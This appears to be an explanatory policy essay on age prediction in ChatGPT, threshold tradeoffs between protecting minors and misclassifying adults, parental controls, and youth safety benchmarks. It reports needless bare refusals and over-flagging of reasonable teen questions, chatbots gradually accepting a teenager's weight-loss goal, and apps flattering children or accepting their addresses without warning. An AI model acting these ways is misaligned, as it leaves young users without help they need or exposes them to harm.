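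A credential repeats any mistake in the original check and excludes anyone who could not pass it. Lueks and colleagues would allow credentials based on facial estimates, but according to the Australian trial, such estimates are too uncertain for this purpose. That objection seems justified, because a credential would turn "probably about 19" into a definite "over 18" for every service that accepted it.

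### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI begins with evidence it already has. When it introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said it used signals such as the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. Its current help page adds the general topics someone talks about. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives each signal.

The prediction can override a stated birth date, and it can change. If the girl claimed to be 22 when she signed up, months of questions about Year 10 chemistry might move her into the teen version. Users moved this way receive an email and a prompt to verify their age.

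Age prediction requires no extra effort from users and is probably hard to evade, since it uses the whole history of an account. It might also detect when a child starts using an adult's account. But it works poorly when an account has little history, and Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on its accuracy. They doubt that it can easily distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old by their behaviour. A developer that wanted to give 16-year-olds more control than younger teenagers would therefore probably have to trust users' stated birth dates or ask for proof of age.

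Google uses similar signals, but Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, argues in Tech Policy Press that prediction has a bigger role at ChatGPT. It is ChatGPT's first safeguard, whereas other platforms often have obstacles such as app store checks or credit cards.

OpenAI applies the teen protections when it is unsure of a user's age, so the maths tutor may have to appeal. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, asks for a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on his country, and deletes what he submits within seven days. OpenAI receives only his date of birth or an estimated age.

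The selfie is least useful for adults who look like teenagers. Persona supplied facial age estimation software for the Australian trial, and any such software will often be unable to tell that a 19-year-old student is an adult. She can still send an ID if she has one. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting the age of the account's user. This helps the tutor, but if the check mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, OpenAI has turned off the age prediction that might have corrected the mistake.

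Some adult subscribers have complained about being put in the teen version of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if asked for a selfie. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on topics that interest teenagers may contribute to these mistakes. The complaints can't show how common the mistakes are, because adults whom OpenAI classifies correctly have no reason to post about it.

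### The 12% of minors taken for adults

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder adds that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have received the adult version.

The figure emerged during the dispute over erotic conversations for adults, a feature that OpenAI had postponed partly because of technical problems. The company had promised in January to keep improving the predictions, and it now says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect".

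OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer rate. In August, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that the company had released no data on either kind of mistake (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

The 12% is also difficult to interpret without knowing which minors OpenAI counted. Suppose 80 out of 100 minors give their real age and 20 claim to be adults. If the system misses 12 of the 100, all 12 must be among those 20, because the others have already identified themselves, so the system would miss 60% of the minors it needs to detect. If OpenAI instead counted only minors who had claimed to be adults, a 12% miss rate would be much more impressive.

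The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

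This test doesn't contradict the 12% figure, since prediction needs an account history and the testers may not have given it enough. However, a real 13-year-old with a new account could also spend her first week in the adult version. The replies suggest that the chat model can recognise a stated age without this changing how OpenAI classifies the account. OpenAI could presumably use a stated age to trigger an age check, but an adult quoting a child or writing a story might trigger it too.

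### What the errors would mean for 1,000 users

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users are minors. That is close to ChatGPT's proportion if the Wall Street Journal's figure is right, since OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September. At a 12% miss rate, the system places 88 of the minors in the teen version and leaves 12 in the adult one. Nobody has published the share of adults it misplaces, but if it were 5%, 45 of the 900 adults would be in the teen version.

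The teen version would contain 133 people, of whom 45, or about a third, would be adults. The system classifies 95% of adults correctly, but there are nine times as many adults as minors. With the same error rates, adults would make up only about 5% of the teen version in a homework app where half the users were minors, and about 85% in an accounting tool where 1% of users were minors.

OpenAI can change these numbers by moving its threshold for applying the teen protections. The middle row below repeats the example. The other two rows use invented error rates to illustrate the tradeoff.

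| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults misplaced | People in the teen version | Share who are adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (30% misses, 1% false alarms) | 30 | 9 | 79 | 11% |
| Middle (12% misses, 5% false alarms) | 12 | 45 | 133 | 34% |
| Low (5% misses, 15% false alarms) | 5 | 135 | 230 | 59% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle protects 18 more minors and misclassifies 36 more adults, or two adults for each minor. Lowering it again, from middle to low, protects only seven more minors and misclassifies 90 more adults, or about 13 for each minor. The remaining minors are the ones who most resemble adults, so finding them means flagging many more people.

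Whether 13 misplaced adults are too many depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm of treating a minor as an adult, A the harm of treating an adult as a minor, and p the probability that a particular user is a minor. On average, the teen version does less harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is when p is above A / (A + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as the reverse, the threshold should be 10%.

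Better software can improve the estimate of p, but it can't determine M or A. Setting the threshold for applying the teen protections is therefore a risk judgment, because it combines a probability with a view of how serious each mistake is. OpenAI makes this judgment for everyone and hasn't published the threshold or the comparison behind it.

The girl's mother would probably choose a high value for M because she fears what the adult version might say about fasting. The tutor might choose a high value for A, especially if he resents sending a selfie. The girl could argue that M is lower than her mother thinks, since the teen version may also refuse to answer useful questions or give her worse answers. M depends on how the two versions differ. If OpenAI introduced erotic conversations for adults, M would rise, and a previously reasonable threshold might become too high.

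Failing to recognize that a girl is a minor does little harm if she wants help with chemistry, but it could do much more if she asks about losing weight. A single threshold for the whole account has to cover both conversations.

### How often minors get past age checks

There is no good estimate of how often minors evade an assistant's age checks. Common Sense Media found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, which suggests that age limits in the terms of use stop few children. The figure doesn't measure evasion, however, because some chatbots don't ask for an age and others allow children.

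Stronger checks can fail too. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) evaluated age checks on pornography websites in several European countries and found that none reliably withstood realistic attempts to get past them. Websites often weakened even strong methods in how they installed them. The study tested whether people could evade the checks but did not measure how many minors did.

Lueks and colleagues conclude that evasion limits how effective any method can be, because age checks make access harder but far from impossible. A method that stores the result of a single check is easier to evade for a long time than one that keeps predicting the user's age, which may detect the evasion later.

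A test on cooperative volunteers can't show how a method performs when teenagers want it to fail. The teenagers who try hardest to evade it may also be at greater risk than average. A girl who is hiding an eating disorder, for example, might have a stronger reason to avoid the teen version than a girl who only wants help with chemistry. A system that missed only 5% of minors could therefore miss a larger share of those who most needed protection. A developer can reduce the incentive to evade detection by making the teen version useful, because teenagers are more likely to stay if it answers ordinary questions about food or sex sensibly.

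### The privacy objection and the proposed remedies

To find minors, a service has to examine adults as well. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 people whose behaviour the system analyses are adults. Lueks and colleagues argue that age prediction in particular may make surveillance seem normal and give companies a reason to keep more data.

In a 2024 Australian study, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with a service tracking their activity to guess their age. About 38% were comfortable with a face scan or voice recording, and two thirds with showing an ID card. People of all ages were most comfortable with tokens that confirm an age without revealing anything else. OpenAI's first method, activity tracking, is therefore the one people in this study were least comfortable with, although it is also the one they are least likely to notice.

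Documents and face scans make age checks more reliable but give a chatbot company sensitive personal information, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A leak that linked the tutor's name to his conversations about his divorce could do more harm than a leak of his ID alone.

Each objection has a proposed remedy, but none removes the problem entirely:

| Objection | Proposed remedy | Remaining problem |
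| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot company could misuse or lose IDs and selfies. | An outside firm checks them, returns only the result and deletes them. | Users have to trust another company and usually can't confirm the deletion. |
| A face scan sends biometric data to a stranger. | The user's own phone estimates the age. | The service can't tell whether the phone has the right answer. |
| The firm that checks ages learns which services people use. | People carry credentials that nobody can trace. | The technology is complicated, and services and phones have to support it. |
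| Age prediction analyses how people use their accounts. | Adults prove their age once, and the prediction stops. | They have to provide a selfie or an ID instead. |

Whether age-check data is deleted depends on the firms' restraint. According to Biometric Update, a preliminary report from the Australian trial found that some suppliers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how someone had proved their age. The report warned that this could lead firms to keep data unnecessarily. An official investigating whether a service checked a child's age properly may want the same records that a privacy regulator would want the service to delete.

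*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes a similar conflict between identifying minors correctly, protecting data, keeping the check easy for users and limiting costs for businesses. Credentials could improve accuracy and privacy but would require more work from companies and probably from users. Using less behavioural data would protect privacy but leave age prediction with less evidence.

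A service can also avoid checking ages by giving everyone the same protections, as the Children's Code allows, although this suits settings such as memory better than advice about dieting. The more closely the teen version matches the adult one in ordinary conversations, the fewer adults wrongly placed in it will feel they have to send a selfie to Persona. The tutor, for example, may never need to if he only wants help with quadratic equations.

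## How conflicting judgments could be turned into a specification

Even if OpenAI knows that the girl who asks how to lose weight fast is 15, it still has to decide what ChatGPT should do. The girl, her mother and an expert on eating disorders may each want something different. Writing their views as rules for when ChatGPT should step in makes it easier to see what they disagree about.

### When to step in

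Let p be the probability that the girl is in danger, for instance of developing an eating disorder. Let M be the harm from a miss, meaning the assistant does nothing when she is in danger, and let F be the harm from a false alarm, such as alerting her mother to a harmless question.

The rule works like the one for treating someone as a minor. Stepping in is better when p is above F / (F + M), because the average harm from doing nothing, p × M, is then greater than the average harm from stepping in, (1 − p) × F. This assumes that stepping in always prevents the harm and does damage only if she was safe.

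Only the ratio between the two costs matters. The weights in this table are invented, and a false alarm always costs 1.

| Who decides | Cost of a miss | Steps in when p is above | Decision at p = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian | 9 | 0.10 | Step in |
| Expert | 3 | 0.25 | Hold back |
| Teenager | 1 | 0.50 | Hold back |

All three accept that the girl has a 20% chance of being in danger, yet only the guardian steps in. They would agree if the chance were below 10% or above 50%. Between those figures, a better estimate may not bring them to agree, because they disagree about how bad it is to step in needlessly or to miss a real danger.

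A developer might try to settle this by averaging. The average of 9, 3 and 1 is about 4.3, which gives a threshold of 0.19, so the assistant would step in. Averaging the three thresholds instead gives 0.28, so the assistant would hold back. Neither method is more correct, and the developer's choice between them would decide the girl's case.

Averaging also hides the reasons for the weights. The mother may think a false alarm does little harm because for her it means an awkward talk over dinner, while the girl may expect to lose her phone. A developer who knew this could make alerts less revealing, so that a false alarm did the girl less harm. If that halved the harm, her threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 without anyone overruling her.

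The mother might change her mind too if alerts didn't work well. If an alert prevented only a third of the harm, its benefit to her would fall from 9 to 3, and her threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.25. She would then hold back at 20%, although her values hadn't changed. Nobody has measured how much harm alerts prevent, so part of this dispute may come from missing evidence.

### Choosing among several responses

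An assistant can also answer carefully, suggest someone to talk to, or decline to answer. Suppose a careful answer gives no calorie targets and suggests a person who could help. It prevents half the harm, and if the girl was safe it costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. Declining prevents a third of the harm and costs half as much as a false alarm. An alert prevents all the harm. With these invented numbers, and p still at 0.20, the average costs are:

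| Response | Guardian | Expert | Teenager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Careful answer that suggests a person | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Decline | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Alert the guardian | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The expert and the teenager now choose the careful answer, while the guardian still narrowly prefers the alert. If the careful answer prevented two thirds of the harm, the loss she assigns to it would fall to 0.68 and all three would choose it. A developer may therefore do more to resolve the disagreement by improving the careful answer than by negotiating over the threshold.

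Several of the 19 people who work with vulnerable young people interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) thought a chatbot's refusal could leave a young person worse off, especially one who already believed that nobody would help. The interviewees included social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each saw two or three invented messages from young people, with two real chatbot replies to each.

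Changing the subject may not be much better than refusing. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, also counts replies that change the subject as refusals. So a reply about self-esteem that never mentions food might feel to the girl like a polite refusal.

Telling a child to talk to a particular person can also go wrong. One of the practitioners criticised a reply that told a hungry child to talk to a parent, because the parent might have an addiction. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models answer children aged 7 to 11. Of 65 replies to questions in which a relative might be causing the harm, about 25% recommended a parent or relative without qualification, and only 31% explicitly recommended an adult who wasn't involved. A rule that said "suggest a parent" could send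 the boy with a violent father back to him.

Many of the practitioners wanted a chatbot to ask about the situation before giving advice. A question does little harm if the girl is safe, and her answer may raise or lower p a lot. However, these are professional opinions about single replies, and the researchers didn't follow any real children.

### What parents want a chatbot to do

Parents don't always want the alert or refusal that this example might suggest. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed each parent up to 12 invented exchanges, as time allowed, and asked how the chatbot should have replied. In one exchange, a child asks how to open a door without a key, and in another, a child types "I love you."

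| What parents wanted in at least one exchange | Parents out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining a danger | 19 |
| Ask what the child meant, or offer emotional support | 17 |
| Send the child to a parent or another source of help | 16 |
| Refuse, or remove part of the reply | 14 |
| Make the reply suit the child's age | 9 |

Only six parents specifically asked for a refusal with an explanation. One parent thought the chatbot seemed "broken" when it refused to discuss the locked door and didn't ask why. Parents also objected to replies that gave children ideas, such as one suggesting that a child who couldn't get past a school firewall should wait until they got home.

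Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Many wanted more than one of these. Parents of older children were less likely to ask for transcripts. The information parents wanted depended mainly on their child, but the replies they wanted from the chatbot also varied from one exchange to the next. A guardian could therefore choose an alert setting once and leave it, but a single "strict" or "relaxed" setting for replies would suit some conversations badly.

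The study probably exaggerates how much parents disagree. Four other parents had rated 66 exchanges beforehand, and the researchers kept 12 realistic ones that had divided them. None of the 12 was about dieting or self-harm. Driscoll and colleagues also didn't ask any children, so we don't know whether a 15-year-old would welcome a chatbot that asked what she meant or find it nosy.

### Dividing the decisions

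Letting one party make every decision would cause problems with at least one of four requests: venting about a friend, dieting advice, romantic roleplay, and help with thoughts of self-harm.

If a legislature fixed every reply, it would have to describe ordinary sympathy in advance, and New York's ban on flattery shows how difficult that is. Experts could write better replies to venting, but they disagree about romance, and their defaults can't account for a particular girl's recent treatment for an eating disorder. A guardian could supply that medical history, but a violent father might use the same authority to turn off advice about self-harm. If teenagers decided everything, a girl could get a crash diet just by asking for one.

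These failures suggest a division in which each party decides what it is best placed to judge. This is one possible version:

| Request | Minimum set by law | Expert default | A guardian can change | Left to the teenager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venting | No pretending to be human | Listen, ask questions, mention people who could help | Hours of use | What to discuss, and keeping it private |
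| Dieting | No promotion of disordered eating | Ask why, and give ordinary advice about food | Add caution, for example after an illness | Whether to explain the context |
| Romantic roleplay | Nothing sexually explicit | Off | Allow mild love stories for an older teenager | Whether to take part |
| Self-harm | No instructions, and always offer crisis help | Ask about immediate danger, and alert someone in an emergency | Add another trusted adult | Which trusted adult to alert first |

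As guardian, the mother can make ChatGPT more cautious about dieting, but she can't get it to help her daughter with fasting. The daughter can mention Saturday's weigh-in, which might change how the assistant explains itself, but no reason she gives would get it to provide a crash diet.

Romantic roleplay is the only request here for which a guardian could relax the default. Because experts disagree about it, there is more reason to let families decide according to their own values. The setting should cover love stories in general, or a hostile parent could allow stories about a boy and a girl and block those about two boys. OpenAI currently bans romantic language with minors, so guardians have no such choice there.

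OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among law, developers and parents. European law would require every developer to have safety policies for minors, including rules against restrictive diet coaching and against graphic or immersive sexual roleplay. Developers would apply protective defaults whenever they were unsure of someone's age. Parents could set blackout hours and turn off memory, and would receive alerts by default if a teenager with a linked account expressed suicidal intent. They would also be notified if the teenager changed a setting the parents had chosen.

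The blueprint says little about what teenagers should control, apart from mentioning the child's age and rights in connection with some notices to parents. It also closely resembles what ChatGPT already does, so a law based on it would probably cost OpenAI less than its competitors. The Virginia commission's *Supplementary Report* (2026) gives users more say. It recommends that legislation limit extreme harms for everyone, then require defaults that respect privacy and options that suit different users. Under its approach, laws would regulate design features instead of content, so someone other than the legislature would probably decide the details of dieting advice.

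### Objections to personal settings

Few guardians use the controls they already have, so any new ones may also go unused. A developer could reduce the work for guardians by asking them two or three questions when they link an account and applying expert defaults to everything else. This wouldn't help families who never link accounts, so the defaults have to be good enough on their own.

Settings also make an assistant harder to test. Five settings with three levels each produce 243 combinations, and a developer can't examine all of them properly. The developer could instead offer a few tested combinations, though these would fit each family less exactly.

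Another objection is that personal settings can turn into surveillance. Driscoll and colleagues suggest making children's conversations private by default and requiring parents to give a purpose and a time limit for seeing more. The girl's mother might ask for a month of alerts about eating because of the skipped dinners. Her daughter would know about the request, and the alerts would stop after the month. The mother might worry that her daughter would hide an illness until then, but she could renew the request.

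Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that children may also get around the settings. A teenager who helped choose the settings would have less reason to open a second account, though nobody has tested this with chatbots.

### How a written rule becomes a reply

Whoever decides, a developer has to turn the decision into something a computer can apply. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes one method. In March 2026, OpenAI published teen-safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable AI model that checks content against a written policy.

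A company running a homework app would give the model a policy and either a pupil's message or the app's draft reply. The model would reason about whether the content broke the policy and return a decision. The company's software would then block the reply, replace it or let it through. Companies can also run the model on old conversations to look for problems.

The first six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. They cover two of the four test requests, dieting and romantic roleplay. Self-harm and emotional dependence on the assistant don't have policies of their own. OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says it doesn't include all the company's internal policies.

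Common Sense Media and everyone.AI, an organisation that studies AI's effects on children, advised on what the policies should cover, how to structure them and how to handle borderline cases. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the policies help set "a meaningful safety floor". Everyone.AI later wrote its own policy on overreliance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention consulting teenagers or guardians.

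The wording of such a policy sets a threshold even without numbers. A policy against "any discussion of weight loss" would catch the girl's question, while one against "instructions for extreme dieting" might not. The first implies that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The company using the policy makes a second judgment when it decides what happens after a match, since blocking the reply harms a user who is not at risk more than adding a sentence about where to get help.

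Content policies also miss some dangers that depend on context. Cha and colleagues showed practitioners a message from a 14-year-old who wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One chatbot simply suggested gifts. A list of gifts contains nothing graphic, so a filter for graphic sexual content would probably let the reply through.

A filter can rewrite a bad reply instead of blocking it. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this for teenagers. The system first sorts the teenager's message into one of five areas, such as self-harm or substance use. The assistant then drafts a reply, and the system checks whether the draft is unsafe or a refusal. If it is either, the system removes the harmful parts and adds guidance suited to the area. Acceptable drafts go through unchanged.

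An and colleagues report that this substantially reduced both unsafe replies and refusals. But the sorting step was right about 85% of the time, so roughly one message in seven would get guidance meant for a different problem. None of the five areas is specifically about eating, so a developer who adopted the system would have to decide whether the girl's question belongs under self-harm, risky behaviour or a new area. The advice she received would depend on that choice.

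### Testing assistants for minors

Developers and outsiders compare how assistants behave using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or conversations. Someone has to decide which replies pass, so a benchmark also contains risk judgments.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts. KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues, is a benchmark for ages 7 to 11. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers 11 apps, and apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* covers 18 models. *YouthSafe* (2025) instead tests whether software can recognise risky passages in conversations.

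| Benchmark | Who wrote the conversations | Who judged them | What minors contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | AI models, with checks by a psychologist and a child-safety practitioner | Three AI models, adjusted to match 30 parents and the psychologist | Nothing |
| Arif and colleagues | The researchers, using adults' posts about children | An AI model | Nothing directly |
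| KORA | An AI model playing a child | An AI model | Nothing |
| apgard ai | AI models, using risk categories that 24 experts reviewed | An AI model | Nothing |
| *YouthSafe* | 15 young people, 11 of them aged 13 to 17, who shared real chats | Adult volunteers | Conversations, but no judgments |

None of these five benchmarks had minors decide whether a conversation was harmful. Outsiders sometimes overlook distress that the person involved recognises, so all five may miss the same kinds of distress.

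In CAREBench, Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of prompts and GPT-5.4 failed 58.0%. Only four of the 12 risk areas involve a child using the assistant, and the others mostly involve people trying to exploit children, so these totals are a weaker measure of how the models treat teenagers than they seem. In the four relevant areas, Claude Fable 5 did worse than it did overall, failing 26% of the prompts about using AI as a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependence. GPT-5.5, which did much better overall than GPT-5.4, failed 44% of the prompts about dependence. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

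Claude Opus 4.6's judgments carried 70% of the weight in CAREBench's grades, which might favour other Claude models. But the combined grades matched parents' labels about as well as parents matched one another. Two parents labelling the same replies agreed 78% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models may mean little.

In korabench's earlier test of 32 models, the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios. Scores rose by 26 points out of 100 when testers told the models that the user was a child of a particular age. Arif and colleagues found a similar rise, of about 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Models can evidently be much more careful with children than they are by default, so mistakes about age matter a great deal.

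Real apps also did badly with KORA's simulated children, failing 47% of 1,144 conversations. Ten of the 11 apps accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without a warning. Apps that flattered children less tended to be safer, which gives some support to the laws against excessive praise.

The results most relevant to the girl come from apgard ai, which found that failures in conversations about eating often began with a sympathetic and careful first reply, after which the model gradually accepted the young person's goal of losing weight. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) studies this kind of change for ages 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Its scenarios vary whether a teenager reveals less, declines help or argues with a limit, and it records late responses separately from harmful ones.

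The same one-line refusal could pass CAREBench and fail KIDBench. CAREBench doesn't count needless refusals. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues consider some kind of refusal or redirection right for every prompt, and they found that a program that always replied "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would pass 99.9% of the time. KIDBench treats a refusal without guidance as a failure, and Arif and colleagues found this failure in 84% of replies about self-harm.

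Some benchmarks also treat reasonable questions as dangerous. Cha and colleagues mention one that flags a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. That question probably doesn't belong in a maths lesson, but a 16-year-old going to a party has good reason to ask it.

**Values.** Apgard ai wants models to treat secrecy about self-harm as a safety concern instead of a privacy preference. Many parents would agree, but a teenager hiding scars from an abusive father needs to keep them secret from him and tell someone else. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes national identity and views on work and success among its risk areas, which an American developer might regard as matters of opinion. A high score on either benchmark shows partly that a model shares the benchmark designers' values.

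Benchmarks could also weight each failure by its severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example based on American teenagers' mental health. Experts helped set weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for four levels of severity, so the worst failures count ten times as much as mild ones. These weights are a written version of M. A guardian or teenager who disagreed could recalculate the score with different weights.

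### Asking the public and teenagers

In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that promotes public involvement in technology, asked the public how a model should behave. About 1,000 demographically representative people drafted principles online, and the partners used these to train a model, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that alignment could become more democratic. That performance shows that training on public principles needn't make a model worse, but it can't show whose values are right.

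OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and changed some of the text where they didn't.

Both projects were about AI behaviour in general, and no developer appears to have trained a model on rules that minors helped to write. The closest equivalent is youth consultation on public policy, such as the Canadian forums described in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Forum Report*. But most of those participants were probably adults, and their recommendations were for government. In *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa (2026) ask why the debate leaves teenagers out.

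Most people can't judge clinical risk, which is one reason not to rely on public input. A developer could address this by asking different people about different parts of the threshold rule. Specialists would estimate p, for example how often a question like the girl's comes before an eating disorder. Without needing medical training, teenagers could describe how a false alarm harms them, and guardians could describe what they fear from a miss.

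*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists three further difficulties from OpenAI's earlier experiments with public input: opinions change often, participants may not be typical, and views on divisive subjects are hard to combine. Changes in opinion are the easiest to handle, because OpenAI already revises its teen rules within months. On divisive subjects, a developer could publish each group's preferred threshold instead of an average and explain which one it chose. A legal minimum would still have to protect unpopular minorities, such as gay teenagers in places where most parents would block their questions.

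Finding typical participants is harder when they are minors. Research with minors often requires a parent's consent, so those at the highest risk are the least likely to take part, and children may hide sensitive facts if they doubt that their answers will stay private. Cha and colleagues interviewed practitioners partly for these reasons. Social workers can describe many teenagers who would never join a survey, but they mostly meet those whose problems have come to an adult's attention. A developer could also ask 18- to 21-year-olds what would have helped them at 14. This wouldn't require their parents' consent, but their memories may be unreliable and chatbots have changed since then.

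Public input may also have no effect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored these methods without meaningfully adopting them. Before a consultation begins, a developer could promise to publish every recommendation with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The developer could still reject what teenagers said about alerts, but they could read why.
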